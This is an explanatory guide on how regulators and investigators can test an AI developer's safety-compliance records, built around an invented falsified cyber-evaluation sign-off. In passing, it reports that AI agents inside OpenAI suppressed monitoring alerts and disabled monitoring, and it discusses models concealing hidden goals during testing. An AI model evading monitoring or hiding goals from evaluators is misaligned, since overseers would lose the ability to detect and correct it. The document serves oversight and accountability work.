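A developer that wants a diligence defence, or credit for its compliance programme, has to show that staff followed the safety policy and that somebody noticed when they did not. A prosecutor or customer trying to prove the opposite needs mostly the same records. The developer writes nearly all of these records itself, so an investigator has to know how each kind can mislead as well as what it can prove.

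### The prosecutors' three questions

American prosecutors judge compliance programmes using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential* reports that this edition still guided assessments in 2026. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance specifically for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, as Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains.

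Under the 2024 edition, prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. An AI developer would need records such as these to answer:

| Question | What prosecutors look for | Records at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Rules that fit the company's own risks, and training for the people who approve things | The risk assessment behind the testing rules, earlier versions of the rules, training for people who approve releases |
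| Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources? | Staff with the seniority, money and independence to object | Staffing and budget of the safety team, requests that managers refused, releases that the team delayed |
| Does it work in practice? | Checks that find breaches, and managers who act on them | Evaluation logs, release sign-offs, exceptions, access logs, audit findings, discipline |

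Prosecutors ask these questions about two dates, the day of the offence and the day they decide whether to charge. Better controls that a developer adopts after a scandal help only with the second. If the programme caught the misconduct in time for the company to remedy and report it, the Department of Justice tells prosecutors to treat that as a strong sign that the programme was working.

### Records of testing and release

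An evaluation log is the file that testing software writes as it runs. An investigator should ask for the original file rather than the summary in a release database. The log should identify the exact version of the model, the number of tasks planned and attempted, the start and finish times, any errors, and the tools the testers gave the model. If the log of the invented developer's 400-task cyber evaluation stops after task 212, the evaluation was unfinished, regardless of what the team lead entered in the database.

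A complete log can also be misleading. The team may have tested one version of the model and then trained it further before release. It may also have run all 400 tasks with elicitation too weak to reveal much about what the model can do.

Release sign-offs show who approved a model, when, and which documents they had. Someone who signed four minutes after receiving a 150-page report probably did not read it. Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal, and a reviewer can similarly ask an AI developer for a list of releases that its safety team delayed. If the team has approved forty releases in a row, the engineers may be very careful, or the team may have no real power to refuse.

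If the policy allows exceptions, the developer should record each one in a register with a reason, an approver and an expiry date. Approval given after the event does more to excuse a breach than to prevent one. An empty register could mean that everyone followed the rules or that people skip steps without asking.

Access logs for model weights are useful when an investigator can match them with other records. If the policy requires a written justification and a colleague's approval, each entry should have both. An access log identifies the account, not the person using it, and covers only systems where logging is on. The faulty setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors also switched off logging, so the lack of alerts during the eleven months it was in place proved nothing.

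A developer can easily inflate its safety team's headcount by including researchers who never check a release. Vacancies, turnover, computing budget and refused requests are more informative. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that. Only OpenAI's internal allocation records could show whether it kept the promise.

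Messages between staff often contain explanations that the formal records leave out. Prosecutors therefore ask which messaging apps employees use for work, how those apps are set to delete messages, and whether the company has ever disciplined anyone for breaking its rules on keeping messages. If a launch team discusses its deadlines in an app that deletes everything after a day, the official channel may look reassuring only because staff had the awkward conversations elsewhere.

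### Internal audits

An investigator should ask for the audit plan, the full reports, and the register that tracks each finding until someone fixes it. The plan shows whether the audits covered the areas where the risk was. Prosecutors ask which audits would have detected the misconduct and whether those audits took place. At the invented developer, that audit would compare database entries with test logs, and in version A nobody had done one.

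Repair times show how seriously managers take the findings, but an average can hide a long delay on a serious one. Suppose auditors report ten problems. Managers fix nine minor ones in 20 days each and take 300 days to close a gap in the release process. The average of 48 days and the median of 20 both look acceptable. The investigator should therefore sort the findings by severity. The auditors' original ratings should be used for this, because a manager can meet a deadline by getting a finding downgraded.

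Repeat findings are the best sign that a repair failed. If auditors find an unfinished evaluation in March and another in September, the company probably corrected the first record without changing whatever had allowed the mistake. A new title can make the second finding look like a different problem, so it helps to compare causes instead of titles. It also helps to ask what evidence the auditors needed before they closed a finding, because at some companies a manager's promise to deal with it is enough.

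Few developers have publicly promised much internal auditing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Seven policies scored 0% for internal audit, which means they did not mention it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%.

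A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 75% for governance, which includes auditing, compared with a median of 20%. Most developers could therefore promise much more by copying their competitors' provisions.

These scores measure what the policies contain, not what the companies do. A developer may audit itself thoroughly without having promised to. It may also break its promises, and Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its policy committed it to sharing those results. The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI, the group behind the study, helped write G42's policy, which came third.

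Some promises should leave specific records that an investigator can request. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to track and investigate reports that staff have broken the framework, and to act on those it substantiates, so there should be a list of these reports with an outcome for each. Anthropic has promised quarterly updates to its board, so there should also be a file of those updates.

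### Discipline

The most useful disciplinary record is an anonymised list that gives each breach, the employee's rank, how the company found out, how long the investigation took, and what happened to the employee. If a company dismisses a junior engineer for skipping a test but quietly moves a director to another team for the same breach, it is not enforcing its rule consistently. Prosecutors look for such differences between ranks, offices and business units. They also ask whether the company held managers responsible for misconduct by the people they supervised.

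Formal warnings may matter less than pay and promotion. Prosecutors ask how much pay the company has cancelled or recovered because of compliance failures, and whether staff could meet their commercial targets while following the rules. If a team lead's bonus depends on the launch date and the evaluation cannot finish by then, the developer is paying the lead to break the policy. An investigator should check whether people found to have skipped steps appear on the next promotion list.

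A year without any discipline is ambiguous. The audit and reporting records for the same year usually help to explain it:

| Other records for the year | Likely meaning of no discipline |
|---|---|
| Auditors compared 200 entries with the logs and found no false ones | People mostly followed the rule |
| Nobody checked any entries | Nobody knows |
| Auditors found twelve skipped steps | Managers tolerate breaches, or all twelve were honest mistakes |

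The last row is hard to interpret because punishing honest mistakes can make a company less safe. American aviation deals with this by being more lenient with people who report their own errors. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A developer with a similar rule might have many reported errors and almost no discipline, yet be better run than one that punishes everybody. Its records would need to show how it distinguished mistakes from shortcuts. In *Angel Brothers*, the trench case, the company could not show that it had a lenient reporting rule or that it had disciplined anyone before the inspectors came.

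Discipline also affects whether people report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory study of reporting systems in companies where punishment is mild and hesitant, which the paper says is usual in practice. As the title suggests, a hotline may do more harm than good if misconduct isn't properly punished. Behaviour in a laboratory is only rough evidence of what engineers would do, but it is a good reason to read the hotline and disciplinary records together.

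### Internal reports and hotlines

Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer fines and lawsuits and paid less, according to *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020). The study analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American firms, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. Its finding is evidence against the common assumption among executives that a large number of reports means a company is badly run.

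The two professors gave percentages in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), based on an earlier version that covered over 900 companies. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more use of the system, roughly the step from an average company to one near the top sixth:

| | Following year | Following three years |
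|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid trouble in other ways, and statistical controls can remove only part of that difference. But the result is strong enough to reject the idea that few reports are good news. The researchers wrote for NAVEX Global (2018) that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling its employees that the system exists.

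The total number of reports is also a poor measure of safety reporting. According to Stubben and Welch, 54.9% of reports were about personnel matters such as harassment, and 15.7% about business integrity, which includes falsified company records. At those rates, a developer with 100 reports would have only about 16 on integrity, and perhaps none on model testing. An investigator should therefore ask for reports by subject, with the date of each, who handled it, and the result.

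In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested whether hotlines work. He sent four inquiries to nearly 250 firms, describing possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asking for advice. One firm in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong page. About 10% did not respond in good time.

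An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), found that 13% of the firms explicitly discouraged anonymity. These firms more often had recent regulatory violations or predicted weaknesses in their internal controls. Soltes also concluded that critics exaggerate how often companies ignore reports, because more than 90% answered promptly.

However, his test could not show whether a company investigated a report after answering it. He quotes a manager at the security firm ADT, whose hotline had received more than seven calls over two years about what turned out to be a theft scheme. Nobody investigated the calls properly, and the losses passed $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited them to $7,000. At Wells Fargo, staff repeatedly used the hotline to report that colleagues were creating fake customer accounts, and officers did nothing.

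A developer can test its own channel by sending a report and tracking it to the end, which prosecutors ask about. Soltes suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide whether to charge it. An investigator should also read the exit agreements. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Until then, a lack of hotline reports at the company would have been little evidence of what staff thought.

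### Whistleblower protection in the United States and the EU

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an internal way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. An investigator can ask for these updates and quarterly reports, and if they do not exist, that is itself a breach.

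The Act also forbids the company from retaliating against these employees for reporting such matters to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

However, this part of SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That almost certainly includes a tester on the cyber evaluation, but probably not a salesperson who hears that the test never finished. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. Both laws give weaker protection to outside contractors, such as the people who rate a model's answers.

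No federal statute is known to protect AI workers as such. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it isn't known to have passed. The invented developer's staff could use older laws:

- Employees of federal contractors have protection when they report a violation of law related to the contract or a substantial danger to public safety. They can report to the agency's inspector general or to a manager responsible for investigating.
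- Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of what it recovers. If the false submission cost the government $2 million, triple damages would be $6 million and the person's share $900,000 to $1.8 million.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and it requires those companies to have a confidential channel for complaints about accounting.

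The Justice Department also pays some whistleblowers under a three-year pilot programme that began in August 2024, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* reports that in October 2026 the department's fraud division told its leaders to design further incentives, including for people who took part in the crime. A colleague who helped the team lead hide the unfinished test might therefore have a reason to come forward.

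EU rules cover more people. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains that every organisation with at least 50 staff must have an internal channel for reports. The 2019 directive behind this rule protects contractors and suppliers' workers as well as employees. It requires the organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act.

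### What the directors saw

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to set up a system for overseeing the company's main legal risks, and must not deliberately ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue over this duty usually lose, because they must show bad faith and not just poor judgement.

Shareholders won an important ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories for a time and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which showed no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no procedure for managers to report problems to the board. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the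 minutes did not show that the directors ever heard about them.

Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had made no effort to oversee it. The case went ahead and later settled for $60 million.

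A shareholder could reasonably argue that testing dangerous models is just as critical for a frontier developer, whose own policy describes the severe harm that could occur without testing. No court is known to have decided the point. The relevant records are the board's minutes, the papers it received, its meeting schedule, and evidence of what happened after a director asked a question. Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to internal documents in 2025, so these formal records are often all that shareholders can get.

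Board minutes can mislead because they are often brief and lawyers usually edit them. "The board discussed model safety" could describe two hours of hard questions or one slide. The papers given to the board are more useful, particularly when compared with what managers knew at the time. If the safety team reported three late evaluations to the vice-president and the board's paper mentioned none, the reporting system failed somewhere between the vice-president and the board.

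In version A, the directors could say that the false record deceived them too, which is a good answer if they had a working system for overseeing tests. In version B, the vice-president may also be personally liable to the company. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

### How legal privilege can hide the best evidence

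The company's own investigation of what went wrong is often the most informative evidence, but an outsider may never see it. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. A developer that asks its general counsel to investigate the false record can therefore withhold the interview notes and probably the report.

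How far privilege extends depends on the court. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that privilege applied to a contractor's internal fraud investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though government rules required the contractor to have a programme for such investigations. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. In EU competition investigations, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged.

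Some companies try to claim legal privilege for documents it doesn't cover. In 2022, the Justice Department accused Google of teaching employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business emails so that the emails would look privileged. The judge did not punish Google, but an investigator who finds a lawyer copied into every evaluation report should ask what legal advice the sender wanted.

Legal privilege protects communications but not the facts they describe. The developer cannot withhold the test log just because an engineer later described it to a lawyer. An investigator who cannot get the report can still ask for the logs, the dates, the names of people with access, and the changes the developer made afterwards. The developer may also want to disclose more, because it is hard to prove diligence while withholding the investigation. Courts generally do not let a company rely on the favourable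 parts of a report and withhold the rest.

The rule is reasonable because staff may speak more openly to a lawyer if prosecutors will not read the notes, and the company may then learn about a danger sooner. A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping routine safety audits separate from legal advice, so that the record of what failed and who fixed it stays available.

### Signs of cosmetic compliance

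Krawiec's 2003 article on "cosmetic compliance" suggests how an ineffective programme can produce impressive records. Lawmakers reward "effective" programmes without defining the word precisely, so companies and the professionals they hire work out in practice what it means. Companies want protection from liability at low cost, while lawyers and consultants earn money from designing policies, training and audits. Neither group gains much from finding out whether misconduct falls, and judges tend to give companies credit for the structures they can see. Krawiec thought this would deter too little misconduct and make companies spend heavily on programmes that might not work.

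Stubben and Welch's results only partly contradict Krawiec. They suggest that firms with heavily used reporting systems tend to have fewer legal problems. Nearly every listed company has a reporting system on paper, so the better firms differed in how much people used theirs. That fits Krawiec's warning about judging a programme by its structure.

Several signs should make an investigator suspicious of a developer's programme:

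- Its reports count activity, such as training sessions and signed certificates, and never how often the checks found a breach.
- The people who must meet the launch date also decide whether the tests are complete.
- The safety team learns about releases too late to change them.
- Staff created or edited many of the records in the days before an inspection.
- After a breach, the company loosened the rule without giving a reason that would have made sense before the breach.
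- Repairs began only when settlement talks did. Mondaq reports that Marnee Rand, a Justice Department official, told a conference in March 2026 that they should start as soon as the company understands the cause.

None of these signs proves that a programme is a sham. A small team may have to let testers approve their own work, and a company may tidy its files before an inspection because it is disorganised. But a developer that shows several of these signs, and cannot show that its safety team ever delayed a release, would struggle to persuade a prosecutor that it applied its policy in good faith.

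### Telling version A from version B

The difference between the first two versions of the invented case is what the vice-president knew. Under the October 2026 directive, federal fraud prosecutors must give "great weight" to management's knowledge or involvement when they decide whether to charge a company. The test log cannot settle this, because it stops at task 212 in both versions. Other records might:

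| Record | Consistent with version A | Points to version B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before the launch | The lead tells everyone that the evaluation is finished | A tester writes that the run stopped at task 212, and the vice-president replies |
| Access log for the test results | Only the lead and the testers opened them | The vice-president opened them before approving the release |
| Release sign-off | The vice-president approved a form that recorded the test as complete | The vice-president approved before the lead marked the test complete |
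| Exceptions and schedule requests | Nobody asked for more time | The lead asked for two more days and the vice-president refused |
| Internal reports | None, or one that never reached the vice-president | A report about the test reached the vice-president, who closed it without an inquiry |
| Pay and discipline afterwards | The company disciplined the lead when it learned of the false record | The vice-president knew of the false record and still approved the lead's launch bonus |

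Some entries in the last column are much stronger evidence than others. A reply to the tester's message would be close to conclusive. Refusing two more days proves only that the vice-president knew the schedule was tight. Opening a file is weak evidence because people often open files without reading them. An early sign-off might reflect a habit of approving everything in advance, which is careless but is not the same as knowing about a false record.

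Version A is harder to prove because it depends on showing that something did not happen. If the company kept all its messages and none sent to the vice-president mentions the unfinished test, that is fairly good evidence. The lack of such a message is weak evidence if the vice-president used an app that deletes messages or usually discussed launches in person. Testimony is also hard to rely on, because the lead can share the blame by saying the vice-president knew, and the vice-president has a strong motive to deny it. The investigator should therefore interview the testers too, and give the most weight to records that people made before anyone knew about the $20 million in losses.

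## Test that evidence as a regulator

A regulator that reads a developer's records closely will catch a careless lie, such as a sign-off dated before the test began. To catch a well-made false record, or a release that nobody recorded, the regulator also has to repeat some of the developer's work and look for evidence that the developer did not produce.

### Seven steps for checking a promise

The regulator should work in this order:

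1. Rewrite the promise as a statement that a record could prove false.
2. List every event the statement covers.
3. Secure the records before anyone can change them.
4. Choose which events to check.
5. Repeat the developer's own check on each of them.
6. Interview the people involved separately.
7. Compare the results with traces left outside the company.

Few promises can be checked as written. For example, "We complete a cyber evaluation before release" doesn't specify what counts as complete, or whether a trial with three customers is a release. The regulator should settle these points in writing before looking at any results, because afterwards the developer will prefer whichever meaning it satisfied. OpenAI and its critics were still arguing about what OpenAI's framework required after GPT-5.3-Codex was on the market.

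| Promise | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| "We complete a cyber evaluation before release" | For every model version, the test log has a result for all 400 tasks, dated before the first customer got access |
| "Access to weights needs a colleague's approval" | For every account that opened the weights, a second person had already approved it |
| "Staff can report breaches anonymously" | A test report reaches an investigator, and the company cannot trace the sender |
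| "We maintain strong safeguards" | None, until the developer specifies which safeguards and how strong |

The regulator should draw its list of events from public announcements, billing records, the model names that customers' software can call and the logs of the developer's computing clusters, rather than from the database it is testing. A model that went on sale without any evaluation may have no entry in that database, in which case no sample drawn from it would include the model.

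The transparency reports required by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provide part of the list. A developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The reports can therefore omit a model that only the developer's own staff use, even if the developer makes promises about that model in its framework.

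The regulator should order the company to preserve its records, including staff messages, and should copy the original logs before asking about them, because a question can alert staff to which file matters. It should also compute a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, so that it can later show the copy is unchanged.

### How many records to check

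If a check takes little work, the regulator should run it on every record. A short program could compare all 400 of a developer's sign-offs with the test logs, and it would have caught the false record in the invented case. The regulator should use sampling only for checks that take skilled people hours or days.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the sign-offs are false, and checking a false one exposes it with probability *d*. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one false sign-off is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. If 5% are false and checking a false one always exposes it, the chance that 59 checks find none is just under 5% (0.95^59).

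| Situation | Chance that 59 random checks find a false record | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false, every check exposes a false one | 95% | 59 |
| 5% false, a check exposes half of them | 78% | 119 |
| 1% false, every check exposes a false one | 45% | 299 |
| One false record among 400, every check exposes it | 15% | 380 |

The formula assumes a large pool of records. For the single false record among 400, the chance is simply 59 divided by 400.

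A clean sample is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 12 of the 400 sign-offs were false, checking 59 would miss all 12 about one time in seven, even if the checks caught every false sign-off they examined. Finding false records gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. Three among 59 suggest a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%.

The regulator also needs to spread the sample across the company. Suppose 20 team leads each made 20 of the sign-offs, and one lead falsified all of theirs. To save time, the regulator might pick three leads at random and check all 60 of their records, but this would have only a 15% chance of finding the dishonest lead. A sample of about the same size drawn at random from all 20 leads' records would have about a 95% chance.

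Random samples are therefore good for measuring how common breaches are but poor at finding a rare one, however serious. To find rare breaches, the regulator should check all of the riskiest records. At the invented developer, these would include sign-offs made in the last two days before a launch and test runs that ended much sooner than usual. If only 15 of the 400 records are in this group, checking those 15 would find the team lead's false record, while 59 random checks probably would not. The regulator should still check some records at random, since otherwise staff may learn which ones are safe to falsify.

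An informant can be more useful than either method, because a tester who saw the run stop can identify the relevant record. In the autumn of 2026, the California Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI and, in the same press release, asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward.

### Repeating an evaluation

Re-performance is the auditing term for repeating a check to see whether it gives the recorded result. Auditors can do this for an AI evaluation in three ways. Comparing the log with what the company reported takes the least work. Scoring the model's saved answers again takes more, and exposes generous marking. Running the tasks again on the same version of the model takes the most.

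The first would be enough in the invented case, since the log stops at task 212. A full rerun is justified when the log looks complete but someone may have edited it, or when the score seems too low for a model of that size.

Even without tampering, two runs of the same test seldom give identical scores, because a model's answers vary. If a model solves 30% of 400 tasks, chance alone can make two runs differ by up to about six percentage points. A rerun score of 33% is therefore no cause for concern, but a score of 45% needs an explanation.

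The regulator's testers may get a different result from the developer's for an innocent reason, such as using better tools or giving the model more attempts. They should therefore run the evaluation first with the developer's exact settings, to check whether it reported its result honestly, and then with the strongest methods they have, to check whether its evaluation was any good. Both runs require the saved model, the original test software and a record of the settings. If the developer deletes old versions soon after release, neither run will be possible, so the regulator should ask early how long it keeps them.

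### Interviews and outside traces

Interviews are most useful for facts that can't be established from the logs, such as whether the vice-president knew. The regulator should see each person alone, ask what happened before showing any documents, and hold the interviews close together so that witnesses have little time to compare accounts. Much of the benefit is lost if the same company lawyer sits in on every interview. Asking people to demonstrate a task instead of describing it also helps. A team lead asked to mark a test complete on screen may show that the system accepts the entry with no log attached.

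Evidence held outside the developer is useful because the developer cannot easily alter it. If a full run of the cyber evaluation normally uses 1,000 hours of chip time and the cloud provider billed for 530, the regulator should ask about the other 470. A customer's records will show when it first had access to the model. Incident reports and victims can reveal things the developer never noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

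### Surprise visits and planted cases

Unannounced inspections give staff no time to finish late paperwork, and they let inspectors check whether logging is switched on that day, who has access to the weights at that moment, and whether anyone is watching the monitoring alerts. American inspectors have some freedom to do this, but only where a statute gives them the power to inspect. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the employer refuses them entry, but that they can get one without evidence of a particular violation. SB 53 creates no power to inspect.

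Even a surprise visit can only uncover a breach that has left some trace. *Testing Compliance*, by the law professors Garrett and Mitchell (2020), argues that companies should create opportunities for misconduct themselves and see whether employees take them. It recommends blind tests, in which randomly chosen staff receive a realistic task with a known right answer among their ordinary work. Many companies already do this with fake phishing emails. In high-risk areas, the paper recommends going further by staging a request for a bribe, or simulating misconduct to see whether colleagues report it.

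Few companies seem to test themselves this way. Garrett and Mitchell examined what the hundred largest American companies publish about compliance. Seventy-six described training and ninety described some kind of audit or assessment, but almost all of those ninety described only a channel for reports and a committee that could investigate them. The survey would not include testing that companies keep private, but compliance officers and lawyers had also told Garrett and Mitchell that such testing was unusual.

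Garrett and Mitchell use the term "compliance trap" for the reasons companies and authorities avoid testing compliance programmes. Part of the trap is the problem Jennifer Arlen described in 1994, that a company's own checks can produce evidence against it. Garrett and Mitchell add that after announcing a tough settlement, a regulator doesn't want to discover that the programme it imposed has no effect.

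The proposed solution is a law requiring companies to test their programmes and report the results confidentially to the federal government. The report would describe the test method and give summary figures, without details of individual incidents. Regulators could not use it for enforcement, and neither they nor private claimants could use it in court, except to punish a company for failing to report. A company could disclose its results in its own defence.

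The protection would remove much of the fear, but it may be too broad, because it also covers evidence from the reviews behind the report. In version C of the invented case, the developer might claim that the audit that found the false record was one of these reviews, so customers could not use it in court. A narrower rule could protect the statistics but still let anyone use a real breach, and the records that prove it, as evidence.

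At an AI developer, a tester could plant ten unfinished evaluations in the release queue over a year and count how many the release team stops. If the team stops seven, the control is letting some unfinished evaluations through, although with only ten cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The result also helps with sampling because it estimates *d*, the chance that a check exposes a false record. Someone outside the release team should hold a sealed list of the planted cases. Without one, a planted record might end up in a real release, or a manager might later pass off a real false record as a test.

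Testing with planted cases can show that a safeguard fails despite years of paperwork suggesting that it works. In 2015, American news media reported that undercover government testers had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### What regulators can demand

SB 53 gives California limited information from large developers without a lawsuit. Besides publishing its framework and transparency reports, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer's safety staff can also report to the Attorney General.

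Almost all of this is the developer's own summary. The Act does not let officials ask for a test log, enter an office or run a model. When the Department of Technology reviews the Act's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who counts as a frontier developer, but there is no similar requirement to consider whether they can verify that a developer follows its framework.

To get the underlying records, the Attorney General has to use an older and more general power to subpoena documents and witnesses in an investigation. The demand must be reasonably relevant and specific, but the state doesn't first have to show that anyone broke the law. If the company refuses, the Attorney General must ask a court to order it to comply.

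The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. For an evaluation, it can demand access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission made its first requests in August 2026.

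| | SB 53 | California's general subpoena power | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Summaries and incident reports | Documents and testimony relevant to an investigation | Documents and information needed to assess compliance |
| Access to the model | No | No express power to test it | Yes |
| Surprise inspection | No | No | No |
| If the company refuses | Up to $1 million for each report it fails to send | A court can order it to comply | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

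Articles 91 and 92 don't let the Commission arrive unannounced at a model provider's offices, although it can do this to companies in competition cases. Its advantage over California is that it can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's account, and can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers.

### The dispute over OpenAI's answers

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how much a subpoena depends on cooperation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced an investigation of the same attack. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, and quotes no objection from OpenAI.

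By mid-November, the California Attorney General had accused OpenAI in a complaint of having "thwarted" the state's investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control but admitted more than 80 to the state.

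OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information. TRT Haber's Turkish report, *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, says OpenAI stated that it was transparent and answered the requests, but in the statement it quotes, the company claims only that it engaged constructively and would keep sharing information.

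Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI volunteered a damaging number, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide everything. But nobody can investigate using only a total, without dates, causes or victims, and the company's public reply doesn't address the charge that it withheld the details. It may have had lawful grounds for some of the redactions, such as legal privilege or the security of other organisations. The gap between 80 and 27 doesn't prove concealment, since the public count might be older or use a narrower definition.

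A judge could settle much of this by comparing what the subpoena asked for with what OpenAI produced and its stated reason for each redaction. No such comparison is public, and it isn't known whether the state asked a court to enforce the subpoena before suing. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get documents, because each side in a civil case can demand them from the other under a judge's supervision. To avoid the same argument, an investigator should define "loss of control" in the first demand and ask for a register of every event that fits the definition, including those the company considers harmless.

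### Logs and audits that are hard to fake

A tamper-evident log makes it harder to change old entries unnoticed. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows. If the developer sends the newest hash to the regulator each evening, the regulator can later detect any change to earlier entries without learning anything about their contents.

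Such a log does not show whether an entry was true when someone made it, so it would preserve the team lead's false "complete". Software should therefore write the entries directly from the test run, and the release system should block any model whose run is unfinished. The models themselves could also interfere with the logging. According to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Developers need to keep the logging on machines that their models cannot reach.

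An attestable audit applies the same idea to the test itself. The evaluation runs in a sealed part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement of which model and test it ran, and the result. An outsider can verify the signature without seeing the model's weights. The regulator must also check that the model on sale is the one that was tested, for instance by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights.

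Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, outline a pilot along these lines. An independent verifier would repeat the developer's analysis inside the sealed environment, with pass marks and a computing budget that both sides know in advance, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed. They think this is feasible now for some analyses of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For models with more than 405 billion, where a regulator would most want the method, they call it aspirational because present sealed environments would slow the work too much.

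### What a model's behaviour cannot prove

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs also object more fundamentally to current testing. A model that hides a dangerous goal during an evaluation gives the same answers as a model that has no such goal. More behavioural tests cannot tell the two apart, so good behaviour cannot prove the absence of hidden goals or deception. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for showing that a model has a given ability or for measuring bias.

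The paper surveys 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concludes that many of them assume a kind of evidence that outside testers cannot yet obtain. The survey is the weaker part of the paper because it checks only four of the texts in the original and says that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill, although the enacted law contains them. The argument about hidden goals doesn't depend on the survey and seems right.

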